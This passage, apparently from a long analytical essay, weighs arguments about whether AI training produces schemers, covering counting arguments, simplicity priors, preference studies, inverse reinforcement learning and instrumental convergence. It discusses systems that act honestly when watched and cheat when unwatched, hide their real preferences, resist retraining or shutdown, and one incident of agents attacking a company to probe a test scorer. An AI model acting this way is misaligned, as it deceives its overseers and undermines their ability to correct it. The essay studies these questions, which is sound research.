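4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

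Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins. A non-schemer has to value the coins, the reward itself, or something very closely correlated with them. A schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness, because any of these would give it a reason to collect coins for now.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument, and he gives more weight to a looser version, the hazy counting argument. The strict version assumes that training is about equally likely to produce any of the individual systems that get high reward, but training might favour non-schemers as a class. In the hazy version, there seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some further reason to think that training won't select a schemer. He calls this version "not especially principled" but says it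 still moves him. He also wonders whether he finds scheming plausible partly because people around him take it seriously.

He puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent, and says he is "just pulling a number from my gut". The estimate assumes that developers used the standard methods of 2023 to train a somewhat better-than-human system on long real-world tasks, and that the system pursues goals coherently and understands its own situation. It also depends on more than the count of possible goals. Schemer-like goals seem common to him, but he doubts that scheming would always be a good strategy, and he finds it a rather specific explanation of why any given system performs well.

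Carlsmith also shows how quickly training could overcome a lopsided count. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, a ratio he chose for illustration, and each step of gradient descent can eliminate half of the remaining possibilities. A hundred steps that select against schemers would then cancel the ratio, and training a very large model may take more than a million steps. But this requires training to select against schemers. Schemers are assumed to get high reward too, so the pressure has to come from some subtler disadvantage, such as the extra reasoning that scheming requires.

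### The parallel with overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parallel argument that has a false conclusion. A network overfits when it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. To generalise, a network has to implement a fairly specific function, whereas an overfitting network can do almost anything on new examples. By this reasoning, there are "more" networks that overfit, so training should nearly always produce one, but in practice trained networks usually generalise.

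Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the training set contains only 992 problems. A function that answers all 992 correctly could still give any of the 19,999 answers to each remaining problem. If all such functions were equally likely, we would expect a trained network to get only about one new problem in 20,000 right. Real networks learn to add, even though the share of these functions that get more than half of the new problems right is so small that Belrose and Pope couldn't compute it with standard high-precision software.

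Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on new examples, which ruled out the possible explanation that networks can't represent the bad functions at all. These "poisoned" networks got nearly everything right in training but scored under 53 per cent on a test where guessing would give 50. Ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5 per cent, even though many bad networks were close to it in parameter space.

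Belrose and Pope argue that both counting arguments misuse the principle of indifference, which they reject in general because of paradoxes like Bertrand's. They think the hazy argument is no better than the strict one, because many researchers once felt that there were lots of ways for a large network to overfit, and experiments proved them wrong. Their credence that scheming will arise spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

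### Does a system have a goal apart from its behaviour?

Someone could accept that counting behaviours fails and still defend counting goals. Under Huemer's principle, we should apply indifference to whatever explains the rest, so if a system's goal explains its behaviour, we should apply it to goals rather than behaviours. Belrose and Pope don't accept the principle, but they also argue that it wouldn't help, because goals don't explain behaviour in the way the principle requires. They reject the view that goals do, which they call goal realism, in favour of goal reductionism. On this view, a system learns many habits that different situations trigger, and "goal" is a convenient label for a pattern in the resulting behaviour.

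One of Belrose and Pope's reasons is that a planner that could serve any goal equally well would have to retain a great deal of information irrelevant to its present goal, so training will tend to produce something more specialised. They also give an example of a system that does contain an explicit objective. A hospital's planning system uses a language model to generate many possible plans for an operation and a second network to estimate each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, then picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If the system considered an enormous number of plans, they would expect it to choose one that happened to fool the second network, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate, not to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery.

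The example shows that an objective inside a system need not describe what the whole system does. It is less convincing for a system that reasons about how the world works and explicitly plans how to reach an aim, because the hospital's second network has only learned which features of past plans were associated with lawsuits.

Belrose and Pope also discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that natural selection cannot produce frogs that aim at flies rather than at little black dots, because snapping at either catches the same flies. They reply that frogs have no inner goal that precise, and that evolution only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. But an advanced AI may meet important situations that it never met in training, including chances to act without human control. Two systems that behaved identically in training could behave very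 differently in those situations, whether or not we call this a difference in goals. Belrose and Pope list which patterns of behaviour become more influential in unfamiliar situations as an open question. So even if we follow them in asking about future behaviour instead of hidden goals, much of the uncertainty remains.

### Answers to Belrose and Pope

Belrose and Pope start their essay by quoting the strict version of the argument, which Carlsmith had described without fully endorsing. He had already explained his doubts with an example. Suppose we want to guess where Bob ate, and his area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If we spread our probability evenly over restaurants, he is ten times as likely to have eaten Chinese food as Mexican. But Bob may simply prefer Mexican food. Since we don't know his taste, Carlsmith finds it tempting to spread the probability more evenly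 over cuisines. He adds that the number of restaurants isn't entirely irrelevant, because a cuisine with more restaurants has more variety in quality.

As with the book of unknown colour, the probability in this example depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. Carlsmith's hazy argument leaves the probability of scheming somewhere between what counting individual systems and counting classes would suggest. The hazy argument is therefore harder to refute than the strict argument, but it gives little guidance on whether "substantive weight" means 5 per cent or 50.

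Another answer is that the parallel counts functions when it should count settings of a network's parameters. Many different settings can produce the same function, and one commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points out that simpler functions correspond to more settings. Counting settings therefore favours simple functions, so it is no longer surprising that a network learns to add. This is a good reason to reject the parallel as a refutation of every counting argument, but it doesn't rescue Carlsmith's version, which counts goals such as paperclips and staples. To repair that version, someone would have to show that more parameter settings produce schemers than produce non-schemers with equally high reward.

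Steven Byrnes, another commenter, says the argument concerns systems that can already plan and deceive. He argues that any goal such a system might have is compatible with good performance in training, because the best way to pursue it is to give the right answers for now. A network that adds numbers can't scheme, so its success is little evidence about a system that can. Byrnes agrees that counting arguments would provide negligible evidence if there were other reasons to rule out scheming.

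The success of ordinary training shows that it strongly favours some networks over others that fit the data equally well. To conclude that it also disfavours schemers, we would need to identify something that generalising networks have and schemers lack. Belrose and Pope suggest a few candidates, including a tendency of networks to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. Their estimate of 0.1 per cent for scheming has to rest on evidence like this. If the principle of indifference is invalid, refuting an argument that relied on it leaves the probability of scheming undetermined rather than very low.

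### A toy example

Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that the space of possible goals is not well defined and seems to be infinite, so "counting" goals really requires a measure. A simple example shows how much depends on this choice. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a system's utility function gives to human welfare, and suppose we want the probability that w is at least 1/2. If some power of w, written wᵃ, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, then

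P(w ≥ 1/2) = 1 − (1/2)ᵃ

We could also describe the goal by k yes-or-no traits, such as whether the system cares about people alive now and whether it cares about their freedom. If all k traits must be right, and each is independently right with probability 1/2, the probability of an acceptable goal is (1/2)ᵏ.

| Assumption | Probability of an acceptable goal |
|---|---|
| Square root of w is uniform | 0.29 |
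| w is uniform | 0.50 |
| w² is uniform | 0.75 |
| One trait must be right | 1/2 |
| Ten independent traits must be right | 1/1024 |

The first three rows describe the same quantity, just as side, area and volume describe the same cube. We could get any probability between 0 and 1 by choosing other powers of w. The probability also depends on the threshold. If w is uniform, a system is certain to give human welfare less than full weight, but the probability that it gives less than a tenth of full weight is 0.1.

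The last two rows show why people who think human values are complicated tend to find counting arguments persuasive. Each extra trait halves the probability. However, this result depends as much on the traits being independent as on how many there are. If a single feature of training made all ten traits right or all ten wrong, with equal probability, the answer would be 1/2 again. If the traits were independent but each had a 0.9 probability of being right, it would be about 0.35. We can't tell which of these cases we are in from the number of traits alone.

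### Bertrand's paradox applied to AI goals

The forum post *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's chords to argue that "random" has no meaning until someone specifies how the sampling works, and that this is as true of AI goals as of chords. To count goals, we have to reduce a complicated mind to a few features that we understand, and this can distort the proportions. The post compares the result to a Mercator map, on which Greenland looks almost as large as Africa. It still gives counting arguments some weight, but less the further they are from how developers train systems. It is equally sceptical of confident optimism and confident pessimism about what future systems will want.

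The best objection comes from a commenter called williawa, who grants that there is no uniquely correct way to parametrise the space of goals. But williawa argues that almost none of the possible ways give a large share of the space to minds that value human happiness. To make friendly goals likely, someone would have to build a lot of specific information about human beings into the prior. Williawa makes the same point about a prior that favours goals with shorter descriptions, and about choosing the parameters of a gigantic neural network at random. Some of the resulting networks might be superintelligent, and some of those might be friendly, but the friendly share would be minuscule.

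The post's author replied that this is "a counting argument about counting arguments". The toy example supports this. Among the parametrisations in which wᵃ is uniform and a lies between 0.01 and 10, the probability that w is at least 1/2 falls below 0.1 when a is less than about 0.15. The share of parametrisations that meet this condition is about 1 per cent if a is uniformly distributed, 39 per cent if the logarithm of a is, and 94 per cent if 1/a is. "Almost all parametrisations" is therefore no better defined than "almost all goals".

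The objection can still be made without counting parametrisations. Suppose that a friendly goal requires a hundred independent traits, and that no reasonable prior gives any of them a probability above 0.9. Then every reasonable prior gives a friendly goal a probability of at most 0.00003, however many such priors there are. To get a much higher figure, we would have to assume that the traits are correlated or that each is nearly certain. If a system's creation had nothing to do with human beings, we would have no obvious reason to assume either, so the commenter's pessimism would be justified.

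Developers, however, train AI systems on human writing and reward them for behaviour that people approve of. The commenter thinks a prior would need this kind of specific information, although it might not be enough. The post's author draws a comparison with evolution. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would give it legs. Yet evolution has produced many intelligent animals with legs, because selection can make legs common. The author says no one really knows how hard it is to set up a selection process that reliably produces systems that don't kill us. The comparison removes a reason to think doom is nearly certain, but it doesn't provide a reason for confidence, because legs help an animal survive, while friendliness may or may not help a system score well in training.

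The commenter's own figures suggest that the count matters less than the dispute implies. The commenter puts the odds that a random superintelligent network would be friendly at one in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹. They raise this to about 20 per cent for a system built on a model that has already learned from existing data, and to perhaps 50 per cent after further training. They say that these were only the first numbers that came to mind, and that almost all the work is in figuring out how the details of training change the odds.

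## Can simplicity or evidence from trained systems fix the prior?

Some people would give more weight to simpler goals, and others to the goals that real training methods are most likely to produce. Either proposal could replace treating all possible goals as equally likely, provided that everyone who used it got roughly the same answer.

### The universal prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, proposed measuring simplicity by the length of computer programs. His proposal led to the universal prior, which gives a hypothesis more weight the shorter the computer programs that produce it. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, writes the weight of a string b of zeros and ones as

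λ_U(b) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

Here U is a universal machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Choosing U amounts to choosing a programming language. The sum covers every program p that makes U print a string beginning with b, except programs that only add bits to a shorter one that already does so. Each extra bit in a program's length, ℓ(p), halves its contribution, so shorter programs contribute more. The shortest program in the sum has length K_U(b), the Kolmogorov complexity of b, and the weight of b is roughly 2^(−K_U(b)).

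To use this prior for AI goals, we would let b encode a utility function. A goal whose shortest program has 100 bits would then get about 1,024 times the weight of a goal that needs 110 bits.

In the formula's sum, each program contributes the probability of writing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A particular 10-bit program, for example, contributes 1/1024. So the universal prior still relies on the principle of indifference, but applies it to programs instead of goals. This removes one difficulty for counting arguments, which is that we can't spread probability evenly over an endless list of goals. The universal prior can give every goal on the list some weight without the total exceeding 1.

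### How much the language matters

The length of a program depends on the language. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The theorem holds because a program written for V will run on U if we put a translator in front of it, and the translator's length is the same for every program.

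A constant that looks small can still change the prior a great deal. Twenty bits is less than three typed characters, but a difference of 20 bits in length changes a goal's weight by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. Two goals can also swap places. In this example the lengths are invented:

| | Length of goal A | Length of goal B | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First language | 100 bits | 110 bits | 1,024 to 1 |
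| Second language | 112 bits | 105 bits | 1 to 128 |

No length changes by more than 12 bits, so the theorem allows this for any constant of 12 or more. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a general bound of 4^c on the factor by which two universal priors' weights for the same hypothesis can differ. If c is 20, the bound is about a trillion.

Neth illustrates the problem with a string that starts with ten zeros. In a familiar programming language, "print zeros forever" is a shorter program than "print ten zeros, then ones". In a language that has the second instruction as a basic command, the second program is shorter. The same problem applies to AI goals. "Follow the developers' instructions" seems simpler than "follow the developers' instructions until they can no longer switch you off", but the second goal is shorter in some languages.

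Attempts to find a privileged language have so far only replaced one choice with another. One proposal is to require a language that has a short translator into some reference language, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that we would then have to choose the reference language. Another is to average over all universal machines. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that this yields the same class of priors as Solomonoff's original method, so someone still has to pick a prior from that class. Attempts to average over all the ways of drawing Bertrand's chords had a similar result.

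The most optimistic reply is that enough evidence makes the choice of language unimportant. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the language matters only when the data are short, and that we can lengthen the data by putting all scientific knowledge in front of them. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) distinguishes two cases. If we fix two languages and then observe an ever longer sequence, the difference in complexity per symbol approaches zero. If we fix the sequence and then choose the languages, the difference can be as large as we like. An AI's goal is a fixed object, so the second case applies when we rank goals by complexity.

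Sterkenburg also questions whether simplicity is what makes the universal prior a good one. The prior's main attraction is that its predictions are guaranteed to converge on the truth for any sequence a computer could generate. He attributes this guarantee to the prior giving every computable hypothesis some positive weight, and he doubts that the preference for short programs adds anything. If he is right, the guarantee gives us no reason to expect a real AI to have a simple goal.

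The choice of language may matter more for decisions than for predictions. When someone uses a universal prior to predict a computable sequence, changing the language changes the number of errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, knew of no comparable theorem for AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses such a prior to choose its actions. They found that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI misbehave drastically.

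### Weighting goals by how training works

The rival proposal is to ask how readily the actual training process produces each goal. The probability of a goal g is then a sum over every network θ that training might produce:

P(g) = Σ P(training produces θ) × P(θ has goal g)

A prior based on the training process has a clear advantage over the universal prior, which depends on a conventional choice of programming language. Training is a physical process that people can investigate.

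Knowing what training rewards can help narrow the prior. A blog post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes that we should expect an AI to have motivations that make it behave in ways that cause training to select those motivations. This rules out motivations that would have led to poor scores. It doesn't rule out several of the standard hypotheses, because they all predict high reward. These include the hypotheses that a system will want reward, that it will want something almost arbitrary in the long term, and that it will have a collection of habits tied to particular contexts. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the model leaves out how a system's motivations might change when it reflects on them.

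The rest of the answer has to come from the inductive bias of training, its tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 study by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who chose a small network's parameters at random and recorded which Boolean function each choice produced. A Boolean function turns a list of yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. A function's probability roughly followed 2^(−K̃), where K̃ estimates the function's complexity from how far a standard compression algorithm can shorten its description. The pattern barely changed when the researchers drew the parameters from other distributions. This supports the reply to Belrose and Pope that simpler functions correspond to more parameter settings.

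*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues for a similar bias on theoretical grounds. Developers often penalise large parameter values during training, and the paper argues that this penalty already acts as a strong prior for short programs.

These results don't yet give us a distribution over goals. Mingard and colleagues measured how often a network computes each function, but there is no accepted method for inferring a final goal from a function, so we lack the second factor in the formula above even if we know the first. We also can't assume that a simple network has a simple goal. A network that already contains a detailed model of human beings might need only a few extra bits to refer to "what the developers want", and perhaps no more than that to refer to "whatever gets a high score".

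The simplicity bias is less well understood than the experiments may suggest. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that classical learning theory has a proof connecting the simplicity of a class of models to success on new data, but that newer accounts, which concern the simplicity of individual models, have no such proof. It also cites research suggesting that a common type of network has a bias close to ideal for classifying images but inadequate for data in tables. Sterkenburg adds that every prediction method prefers simple hypotheses by some measure of description length, so even after finding a measure that fits neural networks, we would still need to know in which situations their bias leads to correct answers.

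### Measuring what current models prefer

Another approach is to look for goals in existing systems. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They tested whether a single utility function could account for each model's choices, and the fit was better for larger models. The largest models preferred x to y, y to z and z to x in less than 1 per cent of the triples tested. Some models ranked their own existence above human well-being.

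This makes it less likely that the models' answers are just noise. Mazeika and colleagues went further and concluded that value systems emerge as models grow. Two 2026 studies tested that conclusion.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences extend to new cases. They wrote seven versions of 100 of the outcomes, with steadily more of whatever made each outcome attractive. They then had models choose between each version and 30 other outcomes, with 20 trials per pair. A model that really values the attractive feature should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. The table gives the percentage of seven-version sequences that passed this test for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

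| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3 | 58.6 |

Every model was more coherent when given time to reason, but the largest was less coherent than the middle one both with and without that time. The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere in a sequence counts as a failure. Other AI models also helped write and check the seven versions. Even so, the results count against the hypothesis that a well-defined utility function forms automatically as models grow.

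Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether models work harder for outcomes they claim to prefer. They first reproduced the earlier finding in seven models, with fitted utilities predicting 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Panels of AI judges compared the entries without knowing which were written for high-ranked outcomes.

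The entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, with a confidence interval of 48.7 to 53.6, so the incentive made no detectable difference. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The models could have done better, because when they were told how important it was to perform well, their entries won 76.8 per cent of the time, with a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. They also responded to some consequences, since when winning would fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with entries for a competition that had no sponsor.

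It is therefore less likely that current models pursue, as final goals, the outcomes they rank highly when asked. The study is weaker evidence about goals missing from its list of outcomes, such as getting high scores. It also can't rule out that a model is a schemer, which would have reason to give misleading answers about its preferences.

Some evidence about goals comes from incidents outside such experiments. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 during a hacking test seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than by stealing the answers. This fits hypothesis S, that a system values high scores on its tests, better than hypothesis D, that it values what its designers intended. But agents with many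 other final goals could also want to pass a test.

### Why the same behaviour fits many goals

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function gives each action in each situation a number for how good it is. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, if every action has a reward of zero, any behaviour is optimal. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward changes no decision. Watching a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments can remove much of the rest.

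Real agents make mistakes, which causes a worse problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. A pair (p, R) explains a behaviour π if p(R) = π. They prove that for every behaviour and every reward function, there is a planner that connects the two. One such planner produces π whatever the reward function is.

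Suppose that we see a system answer honestly when people are watching and cheat when they aren't. All of these explanations fit:

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| 1 for honesty when watched and for cheating when unwatched, 0 otherwise | Always picks the highest reward |
| −1 for honesty when watched and for cheating when unwatched, 0 otherwise | Always picks the lowest reward |
| 0 for everything | Acts this way whatever the reward |
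| 1 for honesty, 0 for cheating | Picks the highest reward when watched, the lowest when unwatched |
| −1 for honesty, 0 for cheating | Picks the lowest reward when watched, the highest when unwatched |

The fourth row describes a system that values honesty but lapses when no one is looking. The fifth describes one that dislikes honesty but mistakenly acts honestly when people are watching. A schemer that prefers cheating and acts honestly to avoid correction would also fit the record. If the system later had the chance to control its own monitoring, and planned competently there, it would be honest under the fourth explanation and cheat under the fifth.

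A simplicity prior may not favour the right explanation. Reversing the signs of the reward function and the planner turns the fourth explanation into the fifth, and vice versa. If that takes 3 bits, the lengths of the two explanations differ by at most 3 bits, and a universal prior can favour either one by a factor of only about 8. Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general version of this result. They also prove that explanations like the first three, which we can construct mechanically from the behaviour, are among the shortest. They argue, without a proof, that a sensible explanation of human behaviour is much longer, because it has to specify all our biases in detail. If they are right, a simplicity prior would favour the useless mechanical explanations over the sensible one.

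These results assume a reasonable language, one that can express operations such as reversing a sign in a few bits. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is the single symbol 0, but that person would already have to know which explanation is correct.

The theorem is less damaging for predicting AI behaviour than it may appear. It assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation, and someone who knew that about an AI could predict its actions without knowing its goal. But we have seen a system in only some situations, and we need a theory of its goal to predict what it will do in others. The theorem also concerns behaviour alone. Knowing how developers trained a system, or what happens inside its network, could make some planners much less plausible than others.

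Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about what other people want and when they are being irrational. They infer that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. The same assumptions may not work for an AI.

### Would more evidence produce agreement?

People who start with different priors might still come to agree as they see more evidence. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about when this happens. Let P and Q be two observers' probability functions over endless sequences of observations, and let Eₙ be the first n observations. The theorem requires Q to be absolutely continuous with respect to P, which means that P gives a positive probability to every event that has a positive probability under Q. Then, with probability 1 according to Q,

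sup |P(A | Eₙ) − Q(A | Eₙ)| → 0 as n → ∞

where the supremum is over all events A. The left side is the largest disagreement that the two observers still have about any event. An observer with credences Q can therefore be certain that someone with credences P will eventually come to agree with her, if they both see the same evidence and update by Bayes' rule.

Defenders of the universal prior use this theorem to argue that the choice of language matters only temporarily. Neth replies that they can't have both a prior they can actually use and a guarantee of agreement. No computer can calculate a universal prior exactly, so people would have to use computable approximations, and different approximations don't always converge.

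Absolute continuity is also essentially necessary for opinions to merge, as *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) notes that the theorem has no implications when the condition fails. It fails, for example, when one person is certain that more capable systems will have the same goals as present ones and another thinks they might not. People who start from a very wide set of priors can face a related problem called belief inertia, in which the set fails to narrow as evidence comes in.

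Even when the condition holds, agreement may come too late. Suppose that two observers watch present systems take a million tests, after which developers will release the first system that could escape human control. One observer assigns probability 0.1 to the new system misbehaving, and the other assigns 0.9. Both are certain that present systems will pass every test, whether or not the new system will misbehave. By Bayes' rule, the passes therefore leave their credences at 0.1 and 0.9. The observers agree only after they see what the new system does. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees agreement in the limit but not by any particular time.

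The theorem also applies only to events in the sequence of observations. If two goals would lead to the same observations forever, two people can disagree forever about which one a system has.

Tests can bring the observers' credences closer together sooner if the hypotheses imply different results. Suppose both observers think present systems would have an independent 1% chance of failing each test if the new system were going to misbehave, and would never fail otherwise. After 500 passes, their credences that it will misbehave fall from 0.1 and 0.9 to about 0.0007 and 0.06. But this result depends on the assumed 1% failure rate, which links present systems' test results to the behavior of a system that doesn't exist yet, and passing the tests can't show that the assumption is right.

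## What can be predicted about an agent whose goals are unknown?

An observer who can't settle on a prior over final goals might still rely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. Other writers, including Carlsmith, add gaining power. If the thesis is true, the difficulty of counting possible goals matters much less, because we could expect a capable system to compete with people for resources whatever its goals were.

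### Valuable to have or rational to pursue

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) separates two claims that Bostrom does not distinguish: that resources, technology and so on would probably be valuable for an agent to have, and that it would probably be rational for the agent to pursue them. Predicting behaviour requires the second claim, which doesn't follow from the first because pursuing something takes time and resources and may fail. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few people try to become billionaires. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and develop advanced technology on the way.

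Some people reply that such means would have few drawbacks for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires, which we can't do under the orthogonality thesis. This answer goes a little too far, because a more capable agent can get the same resources in less time and with less risk of failure, whatever it wants. But we still can't say how much it would mind the remaining time and risk.

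### Gallow's random desires

To test the claim about pursuit, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and spreads probability over everything she might want. A "world" is a complete way things could turn out, and D(W) measures how well world W satisfies her desires. Gallow calls her desires randomly sampled if the observer's probabilities meet three conditions:

- The expected value of D(W) is the same number, μ, for every world.
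- D(W) is as likely to exceed μ by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount.
- Learning how well some worlds satisfy her desires gives no information about other worlds.

Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility. If P_A(W) is the probability of world W given that she does A, then the expected utility of A minus that of B is

Σ [P_A(W) − P_B(W)] × D(W)

The weights in square brackets add up to zero, so μ cancels out. The remaining terms are independent and each is as likely to be positive as negative, so their sum is too. Sia is therefore as likely to prefer the first as the second of any two acts with different expected consequences, even seizing a power station and watering a plant.

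With three or more acts, equal odds in every pair don't guarantee that each act is equally likely to come out best. Gallow shows this by adding the assumption that D(W) has the same normal distribution, or bell curve, for every world, with standard deviation σ. The standard deviation of Sia's expected utility for A is then

σ × √(Σ P_A(W)²)

The standard deviation of an act's expected utility is σ if the act leads to one world for certain, and σ/2 if it leads to any of four worlds with equal probability, because high and low values tend to cancel out when averaged. An act that leaves less to chance is therefore more likely to have an extreme expected utility, and so more likely to be the best option and more likely to be the worst. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, Sia chooses the one that leaves least to chance with probability 38 per cent, and the others with probabilities of 33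 and 29 per cent.

Gallow also finds a lower bound. In a choice between n acts, Sia chooses any given act with probability at least 1/2^(n−1), which is 25 per cent for three acts and 12.5 per cent for four. This is because she has an even chance of preferring the act to each alternative, and preferring it to one never makes her less likely to prefer it to another. The lower bound assumes that the description of each world includes which act Sia chose, so that she can care about the act itself. Random desires also can't give any act in a one-off choice more than an even chance of being chosen, because Sia must prefer it to every alternative and has only an even chance of preferring it to any particular one.

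Gallow doubts that the bias towards leaving less to chance favours the means on Bostrom's list. If Sia improves her own mind, she can't easily predict what she will do afterwards. A plan to eliminate humanity might also leave a lot to chance, because its results would depend on how people responded.

### Choices made in sequence

Resources and technology usually become useful later, so sequences of choices are a better test. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia is offered a different prize each day. She can take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes and each is equally likely to be her favourite, she waits on the first day with probability 9/10.

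Two theories of sequential choice both imply that Sia is biased towards acts that allow more choices later. A resolute agent chooses a complete plan at the start and keeps to it, and nine of the ten plans begin with waiting. A sophisticated agent predicts what she will choose later and takes that into account when deciding, so Sia compares the first prize with the best of the other nine.

This bias can work against survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death and face the same choice again if she survives. More plans begin with playing than with stopping, so, all else being equal, a resolute Sia with normally distributed desires is much more likely to play.

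When Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* for comments, one reader objected that the equal odds between any two plans don't answer the relevant question, which is whether plans that begin with improving technology are more likely to be best than plans that don't. The reader argued that nearly all the best plans could begin that way even if any two particular plans were equally likely to be preferred. The reader described a world with a million time steps in which an agent could make small changes from the start or first improve its technology and then make larger ones. Gallow replied that there are more plans of the second type if technology creates more choices, but that those plans may also leave more to chance, and he didn't know which of these opposing biases would be stronger. The reader then suggested removing both biases by eliminating chance and keeping the number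 of available actions the same.

A smaller version of this example suggests that the answer depends on Gallow's third condition. Suppose Sia starts at 0 on a number line and has ten moves. She can take ten steps of −1, 0 or +1, or she can use the first move to acquire technology and then take nine steps of −10, 0 or +10. She can finish at any of 21 positions without technology and any of 19 with it. Technology gives her no advantage if how much she likes one position is unrelated to how much she likes its neighbours. But suppose she wants to finish as close as possible to a target that is equally likely to be anywhere between −90 and 90. Technology then gets her closer whenever the target is more than 15 from 0, which has a probability of 5/6.

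Other commenters on the draft criticised the third condition directly, because agents usually value similar worlds to a similar degree. The criticism is fair, since few of the goals that people propose for an AI treat neighbouring outcomes as unrelated. But to replace the condition, an observer has to specify which outcomes are similar. This is a choice of parametrisation, like choosing whether to describe a cube by its side or its volume.

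### Would an agent keep its goals?

Gallow finds keeping one's present goals the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Suppose that if Sia changed her desires, she would then choose a, whereas if she kept them, she could choose a or b. She could therefore change her desires and get a, keep them and get a, or keep them and get b. If each of these three results is equally likely to be the one she now likes best, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3.

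In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Instrumental convergence concerns only means-rationality. They argue that abandoning a goal doesn't violate means-rationality, because in doing so the agent doesn't fail to take a required means to a goal it has.

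A commenter on the forum post *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* called this a dispute over words. The commenter is worried about an agent that cares about something the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. Such an agent would presumably refuse a drug that would make it a murderer, because it cares whether murders happen and not just about acting on whatever goal it has at the time.

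The reply works for agents like those in Gallow's model. Sia's desires concern the whole course of history, including what happens after her desires change. If she wants paperclips and expects to make fewer after a change, the change has lower expected utility by her present desires, and she will choose it only if every alternative is worse. The timing problem is a stronger objection to the assumption that every rational agent has goals of this form. A system could pursue each goal only while it had that goal, and we would then have no reason to expect it to resist retraining.

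### Theorems about keeping options open

Alexander Turner and colleagues published some of the best-known theorems in this area in 2021, and Thorstad (2024) explains them in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. The theorems concern an agent that moves between a finite number of states, receives a reward in each, and maximises its total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Turner and colleagues start from any prior over rewards and consider every way of swapping the rewards between states. If one act opens up a set of future paths that includes a relabelled copy of the paths another act opens up, then under most of these swaps the first act, which offers more options, is at least as likely to be optimal as the second.

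Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a single state that leads only to itself, so most swaps favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents planning far ahead would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

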